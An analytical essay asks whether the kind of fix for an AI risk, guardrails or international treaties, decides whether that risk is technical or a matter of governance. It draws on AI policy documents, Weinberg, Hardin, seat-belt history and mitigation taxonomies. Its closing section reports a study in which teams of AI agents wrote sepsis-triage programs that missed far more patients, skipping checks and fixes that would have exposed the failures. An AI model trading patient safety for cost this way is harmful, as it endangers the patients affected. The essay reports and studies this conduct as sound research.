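# Does the fix for an AI risk decide whether the risk is technical or a matter of governance?

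## The claim and what its terms mean

Governments and companies have to decide who should deal with the risks that people attribute to artificial intelligence (AI), and a common shortcut is to sort those risks by their remedy. This approach treats present-day harms, which AI systems already cause, as a technical problem because developers can solve them with guardrails. Such harms include sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) and unsafe medical advice from chatbots, and guardrails are measures built into an AI model or product that block or limit harmful behaviour. The same approach treats catastrophic risks as a governance problem because only international regulation can contain them. These risks are possible harms on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, the failure of critical infrastructure or a loss of human control over AI.

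This claim has much in its favor. A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice looks like a defective product. Its developer runs it on its own servers, can find out what went wrong, and can retrain the model or add a filter. If the fix fails, somebody notices and the developer tries again. The developer has a motive to fix the problem because it wants to keep its customers and protect its reputation.

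Little of that applies to a catastrophe. A pandemic can't be undone, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes the general point that remedies after the fact may be inadequate where AI could do irreversible damage. A pathogen would also spread beyond the country whose laws failed to prevent it. States therefore need an agreement, because a state that restrains only its own developers remains exposed to those in other countries and may also give its rivals an advantage.

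### Who says it

OpenAI came closest to making the whole claim in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that "society's likely approaches seem appropriate". They thought superintelligence, meaning future systems far beyond human-level AI, would eventually need "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The AI agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. It would leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

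That is a clear split by time, with an international body for the later period. But "society's likely approaches" include much more than guardrails, since societies also use laws and courts to deal with internet technologies. Alongside the agency, the three men also listed a technical requirement, the ability to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question, so they treated the most catastrophic risk as both technical and a matter of governance.

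OpenAI drew the line again two and a half years later. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that AI "at around today's capability levels" should mostly face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", while superintelligence would probably require close work with the agencies of several countries. It adds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this takes more technical work. Both documents favor light regulation for the AI of their day, but by 2025 that meant more capable systems. By OpenAI's own account, AI had gone in a few years from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour.

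The writer Rohit Krishnan pairs today's problems with technical work more directly. In Freethink's *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, he sorts AI risks by type of problem (technical failure, misuse, social side effects and autonomous AI that behaves badly), by three time periods, and by whether the solution is technological or regulatory. He complains that people confuse solutions for today, such as research into how models work internally, with solutions for later, such as "an FDA for AI". That later remedy is a national regulator, like the American agency that approves medicines, and involves no treaty. But his advice about today's unreliable systems is only partly engineering, because he recommends keeping them out of places where reliability matters, which is a decision about use.

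*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) keeps the claim's split by time but not all of its remedies. The essay examines 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. It separates "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, algorithmic bias and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of AI-enabled power and advanced systems with goals at odds with human welfare. It assigns structural risks to international coordination, as the claim does, but proximate risks to domestic regulation, the governance of online platforms and cooperation by firms. The essay's example of Kenya's 2022 elections suggests why. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions, and a filter inside one company's model does little about bots on another company's platform.

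Many more people defend only the international part. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states halt dangerous advances in capability while keeping access to current, safe applications. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want urgent international legal efforts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate. It also criticizes existing rules for dealing piecemeal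 with issues such as consumer safety, privacy and discrimination. If that is right, regulators are already busy with present-day harms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those harms are a matter for product teams.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for international cooperation on AI risks at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei called managing these risks "bigger than any one company", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), and Altman asked for international standards and fast reporting of incidents. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the British and French foreign ministers supported them, but that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure. US opposition greatly affects whether an agreement can be reached, but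 it isn't evidence about whether one is needed.

Some writers assign the labels the other way round. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* describes many existing harms, such as bias, the exploitation of workers and the loss of privacy, as "primarily policy problems, not engineering ones". It predicts that private safety research and careful model-building will have the largest effect on the risk of an "AI apocalypse", with government funding research and setting controls. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell had the same intuition in 2014. In a passage that appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, they wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". The short-term question is political, while the long-term one is at least partly technical.

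None of these people defends the whole claim, which combines positions that are each popular. Thoughtful people can start from the same split by time and attach opposite labels to its two sides, which is already a reason to be suspicious of the claim.

### Three questions in one

Accepting the claim means answering three questions at once: when a harm arrives and how bad it is, what causes it, and what would reduce it. The answer to one doesn't necessarily determine the answers to the others.

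Iluobe and Selvan draw on an earlier division of AI risks by cause into accidents, misuse and structural risks, the last of which arise from the way AI changes incentives and power. One can infer very little about a harm's cause from its severity. A sexual deepfake and a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help are both misuse, though the first injures one person and the second might kill millions. A chatbot's bad medical advice and the loss of control over an advanced system are both, roughly, accidents, because in each a system does something its developer never intended.

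It does not determine the remedy either. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place", and on how they test them. The claim puts this risk on the treaty side, but safeguards are a product-side remedy. Amodei runs a company that competes partly on its safeguards, so he has a reason to rate them highly. Still, he writes in the same passage that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and a requirement has to come from outside the company.

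Even the question of when a harm arrives and how bad it is turns out to be several questions. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone took apart the labels "near-term" and "long-term" as researchers on AI ethics used them. They found four dimensions underneath, as Prunkl and Whittlestone explain in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020):

- *Capabilities*: does the issue concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
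- *Impacts*: do the effects on society come at once or far in the future?
- *Certainty*: do people understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- *Extremity*: does one look at impacts of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each of the four is a spectrum, and writers switch between them without noticing. One definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote identifies near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Switching like this can make a reply miss the argument it is meant to answer. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving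 soon.

The claim about guardrails and treaties shows the same flaw more clearly, because "present-day" describes when a harm happens and "catastrophic" describes how large it is, so a harm can be both. Suppose that criminals use a model already on sale to shut down a hospital network, and could use it against a power grid. The capability is current, the impact is immediate and the mechanism is fairly well understood, so this is a near-term issue on three dimensions, but it may be catastrophic on the fourth, extremity. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the opposite kind of case when they ask whether injustices from today's algorithms, an ordinary product problem now, could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, expect the effects of AI on surveillance, jobs and military power to become more disruptive as capabilities gradually rise. If so,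 there is no particular point at which a problem for the product team becomes a problem for diplomats.

Crossing borders does not set catastrophic risks apart from present-day harms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes one of the strongest cross-border arguments. It argues that single countries struggle to constrain AI effectively, yet none can escape its effects. But this applies to deepfakes and cybercrime as well as to threats to human survival. The report also cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the European Union's cybersecurity agency counted in a year, of which 322, or about 3%, hit more than one member state. An attack on a single country may still come from abroad. So some present-day harms cross borders and many do not.

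### Guardrails, governance, uplift and open weights

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce a risk from AI. A guardrail is a safeguard built into the model or product, such as one that stops a photo app from digitally undressing the person in a picture. A technical measure works by changing a model, software or hardware, so guardrails are technical measures.

Governance measures work by deciding, requiring or enforcing what people and organisations do. A school governs AI when it bans chatbots from its exams and puts a teacher in the room to enforce the ban. The largest governance measures are treaties. Below them are the principles, codes of conduct, standards and legislation that Stix and Maas count as AI policy, and below those is a single company's decision to release a model or hold it back. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally in the past and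 would do so again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower capability improvements, which a company could begin on its own. ABC News noted that both men's companies had released new models in the week since their calls for restraint.

"International regulation" is therefore one part of governance, and a risk can be entirely a governance problem without needing a treaty. In 2023 OpenAI described a sequence in which companies would first adopt elements of the agency's rules voluntarily and individual countries would then impose them. International regulation also involves engineering. According to AsiaOne, Amodei asked the Security Council for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing. Diplomats can negotiate the agreement, but somebody has to build the verification, and researchers call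 that kind of work technical AI governance.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. If someone fixes a dripping tap with a chatbot's instructions but could have done it just as well with a video, the chatbot gave a correct answer but almost no uplift. The comparison matters for dangerous knowledge because a model that repeats information already available in libraries adds less risk than people might assume from its alarming answers.

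An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. When someone runs such a model on an offline laptop, the developer cannot monitor what they ask or enforce its guardrails, which the user may be able to remove. Treating AI harm as a product defect therefore has a limit, because a manufacturer cannot recall a product it no longer controls. This limit is partly a political choice. At the Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models.

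### What would count for and against the claim

The two parts of the claim differ in logical form, so they need different evidence. The claim about present-day harms is that guardrails are enough. It gains support when a harm declines across most of the AI that people use because developers changed their products voluntarily. It loses support when the harm continues through open-weight models or careless developers, or when a company had the fix but installed it only after a court or regulator intervened.

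For catastrophic risks, the claim is that an agreement between states is necessary. Evidence would support this if it showed that the danger stays high however good one company's guardrails or one country's laws are, because a developer elsewhere can cause the same disaster. Evidence that guardrails or domestic law remove most of the danger by themselves would count against it. An agreement could also be necessary without being sufficient. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says a good outcome depends on solving both an "AI control problem" and an "AI coordination problem". If he is right, states have to coordinate, but it is still a mistake to call the risk a governance problem instead of a technical one.

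A measure that works on both sides would also count against the claim. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can catch toxic outputs today and show how much dangerous information a model contains.

Mixed cases alone should not refute the claim, though, because hardly any risk in any field can be controlled by engineering or rules alone. Cars, for example, need both brakes and speed limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about severe AI harms, where a technical solution or a regulation may close one vulnerability and leave others open. A sensible defender will therefore make a weaker claim, that present-day harms are mainly prevented by guardrails and catastrophes mainly by international agreement.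 That version is harder to refute and more useful to test. The test is how much of each risk's danger would return without the guardrails, and how much without the rules. If guardrails matter most for present-day harms and treaties for catastrophes, sorting risks by date and size is a decent shortcut. If the balance varies regardless of date or size, people who use that shortcut will often send a risk to the wrong people.

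## Can a remedy tell us what kind of problem a risk is?

Sorting risks into those for guardrails and those for treaties means inferring the kind of problem from the kind of fix. People who make that inference may mean any of three things:

- *A definition*: a risk is technical if and only if its fix is technical, and a governance problem if and only if its fix is a governance measure.
- *Evidence*: the fix that works reveals what caused the harm.
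- *An assignment*: the label says who should act, engineers if the risk is technical and officials or diplomats if it is a matter of governance.

In easy cases, the fix, the cause and who should do the job all point to the same kind of problem. If a bolt in a footbridge snaps because the steel is too weak, stronger steel fixes it, weak steel was the cause, and the job belongs to an engineer, so all three point to a technical problem. Most AI risks are less simple, and the three can point to different kinds of problem.

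### The fix as a definition

The phrase "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he wrote that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in unacceptable ways, so solving it means getting them all to change, while an engineering solution requires far fewer decisions. He thought the most important new fix was probably the intrauterine device, because taking the contraceptive pill requires motivation every day, whereas a woman has to accept the device only once.

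Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, define a technological fix as a "technological remedy for a social problem" that makes little use of political power or economic incentives and leaves social norms alone. If the type of remedy determined the type of problem, this definition would contradict itself, because any problem that technology could solve would be technical rather than social.

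The definition also fails when a technical measure and a governance measure would each fix the same risk, because it then classifies the risk as both a technical problem and a governance problem. The claim requires these categories to be mutually exclusive, since it assigns technical and governance problems to different people.

The same problem can often have both a technical and a social remedy. Sætra and Selinger point out that hunger can be seen as the result of an unjust distribution of goods and power, or as a shortage that better farming technology could end, and that neither view need be wrong. Hight and Norbisrath (2021) give a medical example in *The social nature of technology fixes*. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a third of people with epilepsy. A strict diet very low in sugar and carbohydrates helps some of the children among them. In results the paper quotes, 10–15%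 of those who started the diet were free of seizures a year later, but 40–50% gave up within six months because it was too hard or did too little. A child's epilepsy is still a chemical problem when the treatment is a change in what the household eats.

The definition could be repaired in at least three ways, but each has a problem. If a risk is technical whenever any technical fix exists, then nearly everything is technical, including war, which Weinberg thought the hydrogen bomb had come close to fixing. Counting a risk as technical only when no governance is necessary would exclude almost everything, because somebody has to take social action to put a technological fix into effect, as Weinberg conceded. The most natural repair is to go by the best fix, but people disagree about which fix is best, and the answer changes with prices.

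Labeling a problem by its remedy also means that the label can change with new inventions. Weinberg described the shortage of water in dry regions as a dispute between social engineers, who wanted people to use less, and technologists, who wanted to supply more. He argued that if nuclear plants could make fresh water from the sea cheaply enough, the whole issue would become technological, even though the drought itself would be the same. Such a label can describe what people can do at present, but it is a poor basis for long-term plans. Weinberg expected the plants to spread along many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually to produce water for less than ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. Desalinated seawater still costs more than that, even after adjusting for inflation. Anyone who had reclassified drought as an engineering problem in 1966 would have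 relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

### The fix as evidence of the cause

Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. A remedy can work by blocking a symptom or by interrupting the harm far from where it began.

Doctors can sometimes reasonably diagnose a disease by seeing which treatment helps. A remedy's success is good evidence of a cause when the remedy works against that cause and few others. Suppose a headache is equally likely to come from tension or migraine, and a pill relieves 90% of tension headaches and 80% of migraines. If the pill works, the probability that tension is the cause rises only from 50% to about 53%. If the pill relieved just 10% of migraines, its success would raise that probability to 90%.

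Guardrails mostly resemble the first pill. A filter that stops an app from making sexual images of real people works equally well whether the user is a blackmailer, a jealous former partner or a fourteen-year-old showing off, so we can't infer from its success who was using the app or why.

Weinberg did not think that fixes revealed causes either. In August 1965, people in the Watts neighbourhood of Los Angeles rioted after police treated a Black motorist harshly. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, found letters in which Weinberg proposed giving poor households air conditioners to make more riots less likely, because he had noticed that riots seemed to come in hot weather. He estimated that this would cost $40 million for about 150,000 homes. Even if the scheme had worked, it would not have shown that heat, rather than racism, poverty or the police,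 caused the anger. Weinberg admitted that the idea was superficial and "possibly heartless", but hoped it would buy time for deeper social changes. He also admired the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader for being "interested in remedies, not causes".

The best support for treating a fix as evidence comes from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, science policy scholars who studied why some technological fixes succeed. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three rules. The technology must embody most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. And research helps most when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three rules. They work reliably even in a badly run health system, nearly everyone can see whether they prevent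 the disease, and researchers have been improving the same basic device for two centuries. Teaching children to read meets none of them, and no method has prevailed despite a great deal of research.

The rule about cause and effect implies that a technology which works reliably in many different settings acts on something the harm depends on. But most harms depend on several things. A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen. A blanket that cuts off the oxygen will put it out, but the blanket's success is no evidence against arson. Likewise, a vaccine's success at blocking infection doesn't explain why a disease spread so fast in one city. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat the rules as a way of screening technologies within a wider policymaking process, which seems the right use for them. The rules help to predict whether a proposed fix will work, but they don't show what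 kind of problem it addresses.

### Problems with no technical solution

There is a much better argument for dividing problems into technical ones and others, and it does not start from the fix. In 1964 Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had run research at the Pentagon, wrote that both sides in the nuclear arms race faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security". They said this dilemma had no technical solution, and that the great powers would make matters worse if they kept looking for one in science and technology alone.

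In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin generalized that conclusion. He defined a technical solution as one that requires new techniques from the natural sciences but little or no change in people's values or morality. He argued that some problems, such as how to win at noughts and crosses, have no such solution. Nobody can be sure of winning against a competent opponent, and better tools would not change that. A player could win by hitting the opponent over the head, but that would mean abandoning the game.

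His main example was a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share one that is already full. An extra cow earns its owner $100 but costs the herders $200 in lost grazing, shared equally at $20 each. The owner gains $80 overall, so each herder adds a cow. Each then earns $100 but loses $200, so all ten end up $100 worse off, although none of them made a mistake. Better grass would not help for long, because the herders would add cows until the pasture was full again. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as a limit on cows that the herders enforce against one another.

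Hardin's category depends on who gains and who loses from each action, not on which fix is chosen. One can work out those gains and losses before proposing any remedy, which avoids the contradictory labels. The category also explains how Wiesner and York could say that the arms race had no technical solution while Weinberg, two years later, called the hydrogen bomb the nearest thing to a technological fix for war. They were discussing different decisions. The bomb gives each side a much stronger reason not to start a war, which was Weinberg's point, but it does not remove either side's reason to build more bombs than the other.

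In the argument for treaties, states are like the herders who share a commons, because each gains by outpacing its rivals in AI while all share the risk. The same reasoning applies to harms happening today, which are on the other side of the claim's dividing line. If a chatbot company that adds safety checks for teenagers loses users to a company that doesn't, the two companies have a small commons problem.

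Some catastrophes hardly involve such a conflict. An asteroid on course for a city doesn't respond to incentives, and no country gains from letting it hit. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Governments would still have to decide who launches such a mission and who pays, but the problem is mainly engineering. So Hardin's distinction is real, but it doesn't match the division between present-day and catastrophic risks.

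#### Can technology change the incentives?

An obvious reply to Hardin is that technology can change what people expect to gain by cheating. Suppose the herders agree on a limit and a fine, and a herder who breaks the limit gains $80 before any fine. The fine deters him if it is larger than $80 divided by his chance of being caught. If one cheat in ten is caught, the fine has to exceed $800, which the herders may find too harsh to impose. If electronic ear tags expose eight cheats in ten, a fine of just over $100 is enough. The tags make the agreement practical, and methods of verifying an agreement on AI could do the same for states.

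But without a fine, even perfect tags would not save the pasture, because people could see the overgrazing but not deter it. The penalty doesn't have to come from a government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures and fisheries for generations, and many of them relied on neighbours who watched one another and imposed small penalties that grew with repeated offences. Such arrangements are still governance, and tags make them easier to run.

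Sometimes technology removes the conflict altogether. Weinberg liked desalination partly because fresh water from the sea, unlike water from a shared river, "deprives no one of his share". A town that gets all its water this way no longer draws on a commons. So a problem that falls into Hardin's category because it has no technical solution under current incentives can gain one when an invention changes those incentives.

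The history of population growth, Hardin's own subject, supports this. He thought the problem had no technical solution, so people would have to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked. Weinberg hoped the intrauterine device would solve it. Since then the world's fertility rate has fallen from about five children per woman to a little over two. Coercion played a part in a few countries, above all China, but not in most. Contraception helped a great deal, and so did schooling, higher incomes and lower child mortality, which changed how many children people wanted. Hardin's logic was valid, but he was wrong about how fixed the incentives were. Anyone who says that an AI risk can only have a political solution could be making the same mistake.

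### The label as an assignment

Calling a risk "technical" or "governance" might still be useful for assigning work, even if a fix neither defines a problem nor reveals its cause. The sociologist Thomas Heberlein's labels suit this purpose better because they describe remedies rather than problems. A *technological* fix changes the device or the physical surroundings. A *cognitive* fix gives people information in the hope of changing their behavior. A *structural* fix changes the setting in which people act, including its rules and costs.

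Heberlein (2012), in *Navigating Environmental Attitudes*, argues that the cognitive fix usually fails because attitudes are hard to change and have little effect on behaviour. In a Swedish survey, none of the 84 people who disliked hunting hunted, but neither did 337 of the 368 who approved of it. If a campaign won over all 84 opponents, and they then hunted at the same rate as others who approve, seven or eight of them would become hunters. Heberlein would instead remove whatever stops the 337, such as a lack of skills, money, opportunity or friends who hunt.

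A safety device can exist and still go largely unused when the setting does not support it, as happened with seat belts. Volvo began fitting the modern three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959. The US government required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, observers in government surveys still found only about 14% of American drivers wearing one.

In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts, and many other states followed. Use tripled from 14% to about 42% by 1987, and has been around 90% since 2016. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, estimates that a belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45%. If belted and unbelted people had equally dangerous crashes, belts at 14% use would have prevented about 6% of the deaths that would occur without them. At 90% use, they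 would prevent about 40%. The belts themselves were more or less the same, and most of the difference came from coverage, the share of people the safeguard protected.

The laws explain only part of the rise in seat belt use, since publicity, warning chimes and changing habits also contributed. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults, yet roughly seven in ten people in front seats there buckle up. North Carolina provides a cleaner test, because enforcement changed while the belts and the law stayed the same. The state had required belts since 1985, and in 1993 the police began a campaign of checkpoints and fines under the slogan "Click It or Ticket". Within months, use rose from about 65% to about 80%. Enforcement alone seems to have made a large difference.

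Engineers had tried to get the same result with an interlock, fitted to 1974-model cars, that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. As a device it was close to ideal, because it didn't depend on persuading anyone. But drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the interlock requirement in October 1974. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules help to explain why belts did not spread as easily as the quality of their engineering would suggest. A belt provides only part of the link between the problem and the solution, because the passenger still has to buckle it.

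In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the US Secretary of Transportation, treated a device and a law as substitutes. She ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic protection, such as airbags, but offered to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws. The hazard was the same either way, but anyone using the fix to decide whether it was technical or a matter of governance would have had to wait for the state legislatures to vote. Americans eventually got both airbags and belt laws.

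Johnston quotes a letter in which Weinberg wrote that Nader was "converting the problem of auto safety" into a technological one, and Nader was surely right that safer cars would prevent more deaths than lectures about careful driving. But by 1984, the people needed to reduce those deaths were legislators and police officers. Anyone who took the label "technical" to mean that engineers should act would have sent the problem back to people like Bohlin, who had already done their work.

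A more careful defender can say that the label should identify whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a similar principle for accidents in 1970, and it's a sensible one. But applying it requires comparing what different people could do and what it would cost them. That comparison settles who should act, so the label adds nothing, and it can do some harm if people stop comparing once they have it.

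### The picture inside a proposal

A remedy shows how the person proposing it sees the problem. The political theorist Carol Bacchi argues, most fully in *Analysing Policy* (2009), that every policy proposal implies a view of what the problem is. If a government responds to the shortage of women in senior jobs by offering women training, it implies that they lack skills. Offering childcare or investigating promotion panels would imply a quite different problem. Bacchi therefore starts from the proposal and asks what view of the problem it implies, where that view came from, and what it leaves out.

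The way a company understands a problem can leave out much of the harm, as happened at a copper smelter in Montana. Hight and Norbisrath describe how the Anaconda company's smelter began poisoning cattle with arsenic soon after it opened in 1902. In 1923 the company installed a device that removed arsenic from the smoke, and emissions fell to about a third of their former level. The company understood the problem as arsenic in the smoke, and in those terms the device was a considerable success, though some 25 tons a day may still have gone up the chimney. The company sold some of the captured arsenic to insecticide makers, who put it on fields in the South, and the rest piled up. When the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of concentrated arsenic dust lay on the site, and in 1987 the federal government moved everyone out of the nearby community of Mill Creek.

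The tools available can shape how people see a problem before anyone proposes a fix. Weinberg said this cheerfully. He doubted that people would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been ready as a "neat solution". According to *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2018), the philosopher Arne Naess was more critical, and thought that enthusiasm for technological fixes favoured existing ways of life and led people to underestimate the size of a problem. *The ethics in sustainable AI*, a review of research on AI's environmental effects, found something similar. Many of the articles it covers present the problem as carbon emissions from computing and conclude that developers need better tools for measuring them. The review attributes this partly to the disciplines that dominate the field.

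Bacchi's argument applies to both technical and governance remedies. Someone who proposes a filter against sexual deepfakes sees the problem as a faulty app, and may overlook the person who wanted the image and the store that sold the app. Someone who proposes a treaty against dangerous AI sees the problem as rivalry between governments, and may overlook that a few engineers at one company could make the system safer this year. Either view could still be right, just as the designers of a smallpox vaccine understood the disease accurately. Whether a proposal fits the problem depends on how the harm comes about, which one has to find out separately for each risk.

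## How safeguards are sorted in practice, and how they combine

Lists of safeguards show how well the words "technical" and "governance" work in practice, because whoever compiles one has to put each safeguard under a heading. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 measures from 13 documents that governments, standards bodies and researchers had published since 2023. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, included a measure if it was "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". They tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed them, so people did the extraction.

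The team began with four of the documents and tried five ways of grouping what they found: by stage of risk management, by stage in the life of an AI system, by who acts, by the risk in question, and by whether a measure targets the AI model or human behaviour. That last scheme is close to the split between technical and governance measures. It worked best in combination with the stages of a system's life, so the team started from a mixture of the two and revised it over three rounds. They ended up with four categories:

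- *Operational process* (295 measures, 36%), such as testing, control of training data and monitoring after release.
- *Governance and oversight* (248 measures, 30%), such as risk committees, protection for whistleblowers and rules about when to pause development.
- *Transparency and accountability* (171 measures, 21%), such as published risk assessments and incident reports.
- *Technical and security* (101 measures, 12%), such as safety training, filters and protection against theft of the model.

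Another 16 measures fitted none of the categories. They included "avoiding hype", testifying to policymakers and "safety culture", which is more a condition of an organisation than an action.

The percentages count mentions, so the 12% doesn't show that reducing AI risk is overwhelmingly a matter of governance. Training a model to follow human values and intentions accounts for only nine of the 831 measures, while risk management accounts for 125, but one of those nine could occupy a large research team for years. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often documents mention a measure may not reflect its importance or how widely companies use it. They also chose the documents by judgement instead of searching systematically, and left out anything not in English or specific to one sector. Two of the 13 documents, from the American standards agency and the British government, supplied 45% of the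 measures, and guidance for organisations naturally focuses on what organisations can do.

The technical category's 12% share also depends on where one draws the boundaries between categories. Testing, data control and monitoring all fall under operational process, though engineers do much of the work. Moving those three groups into the technical category would raise its share to 40%, even though the measures themselves would be the same. That is probably too high, since some of those measures are policies or paperwork.

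### One measure, several labels

The same measure can receive different labels even within one scheme. *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gives examples for each of its 23 subcategories. It lists background checks on important staff under governance, as a protection against conflicts of interest, and background security checks under technical and security measures, as a way to protect the model.

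Testing before release is a more important case. The MIT scheme puts evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, under operational process, risk assessments before release under governance, and assessments by outsiders under transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that testing and risk management both overlap with other categories, and that the documents don't agree on what risk management means. They cite an earlier survey in which 26% of the AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about corporate risk management.

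*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (GovAI, August 2026), by Isabella Duan and colleagues, sorts five safeguards by level. Filtering a model's training data and training the model further afterwards are at the model level, while monitoring use and controlling access are at the deployment level. The report classes testing before release as "governance-level", although its title describes the safeguards as technical. The MIT scheme differs on filtering training data, which it treats as an operational process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, limits its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) to models and systems, leaving out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture.

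Testing can reasonably be called either technical or governance. Designing a test of whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure takes considerable technical skill, so someone hiring testers would reasonably call it technical. But a test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result, for example by adding a filter or cancelling the release. Duan and colleagues describe testing as informing decisions about release and about the design of other safeguards, which explains why they label it governance.

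### Engineering that serves governance

Some technical work exists mainly to make governance possible. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between possible rules, or give them a way to enforce one. For instance, a government that tracks progress in video generation can see that it will soon need a policy on deepfakes.

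Reuel and colleagues arrange the field's unsolved problems in a grid. One side lists abilities that governance requires, such as assessing a system, getting access to it and verifying what its developer says about it. The other lists what people apply those abilities to, namely data, computing power, models and deployment. In the cell for verification and computing power, two of the problems are how to confirm a chip's location and how to confirm what computation it is running. Solutions would do the same job for AI as the herders' ear tags, but states would still have to agree on limits and penalties.

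Technical AI governance differs from AI safety research, which is meant to make systems safer directly, but the boundary depends partly on purpose. Reuel and colleagues include methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model and for making models hard to modify, but only insofar as they support governance. By that criterion, the same code can be ordinary safety engineering when a developer uses it on its own initiative and technical AI governance when a regulator relies on it to enforce a rule.

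Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes alone for complex social problems. They point out that chips able to reveal a secret AI project might also let someone spy on people using the chips for legitimate purposes.

### A safety officer made of text

Organisational remedies can also be software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) with teams of nine. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

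One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and the budget could cover treatment for only 14. A program that stayed within budget would miss at least half the cases, so the experiment measured how much safety agents gave up to limit cost.

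Working in teams reduced the detection of sepsis much more with some models than with others. The gap was widest with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, where the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. It was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Each comparison used the same model, so the difference came from how the teams worked. Teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Psychologists call the same pattern in people "diffusion of responsibility."

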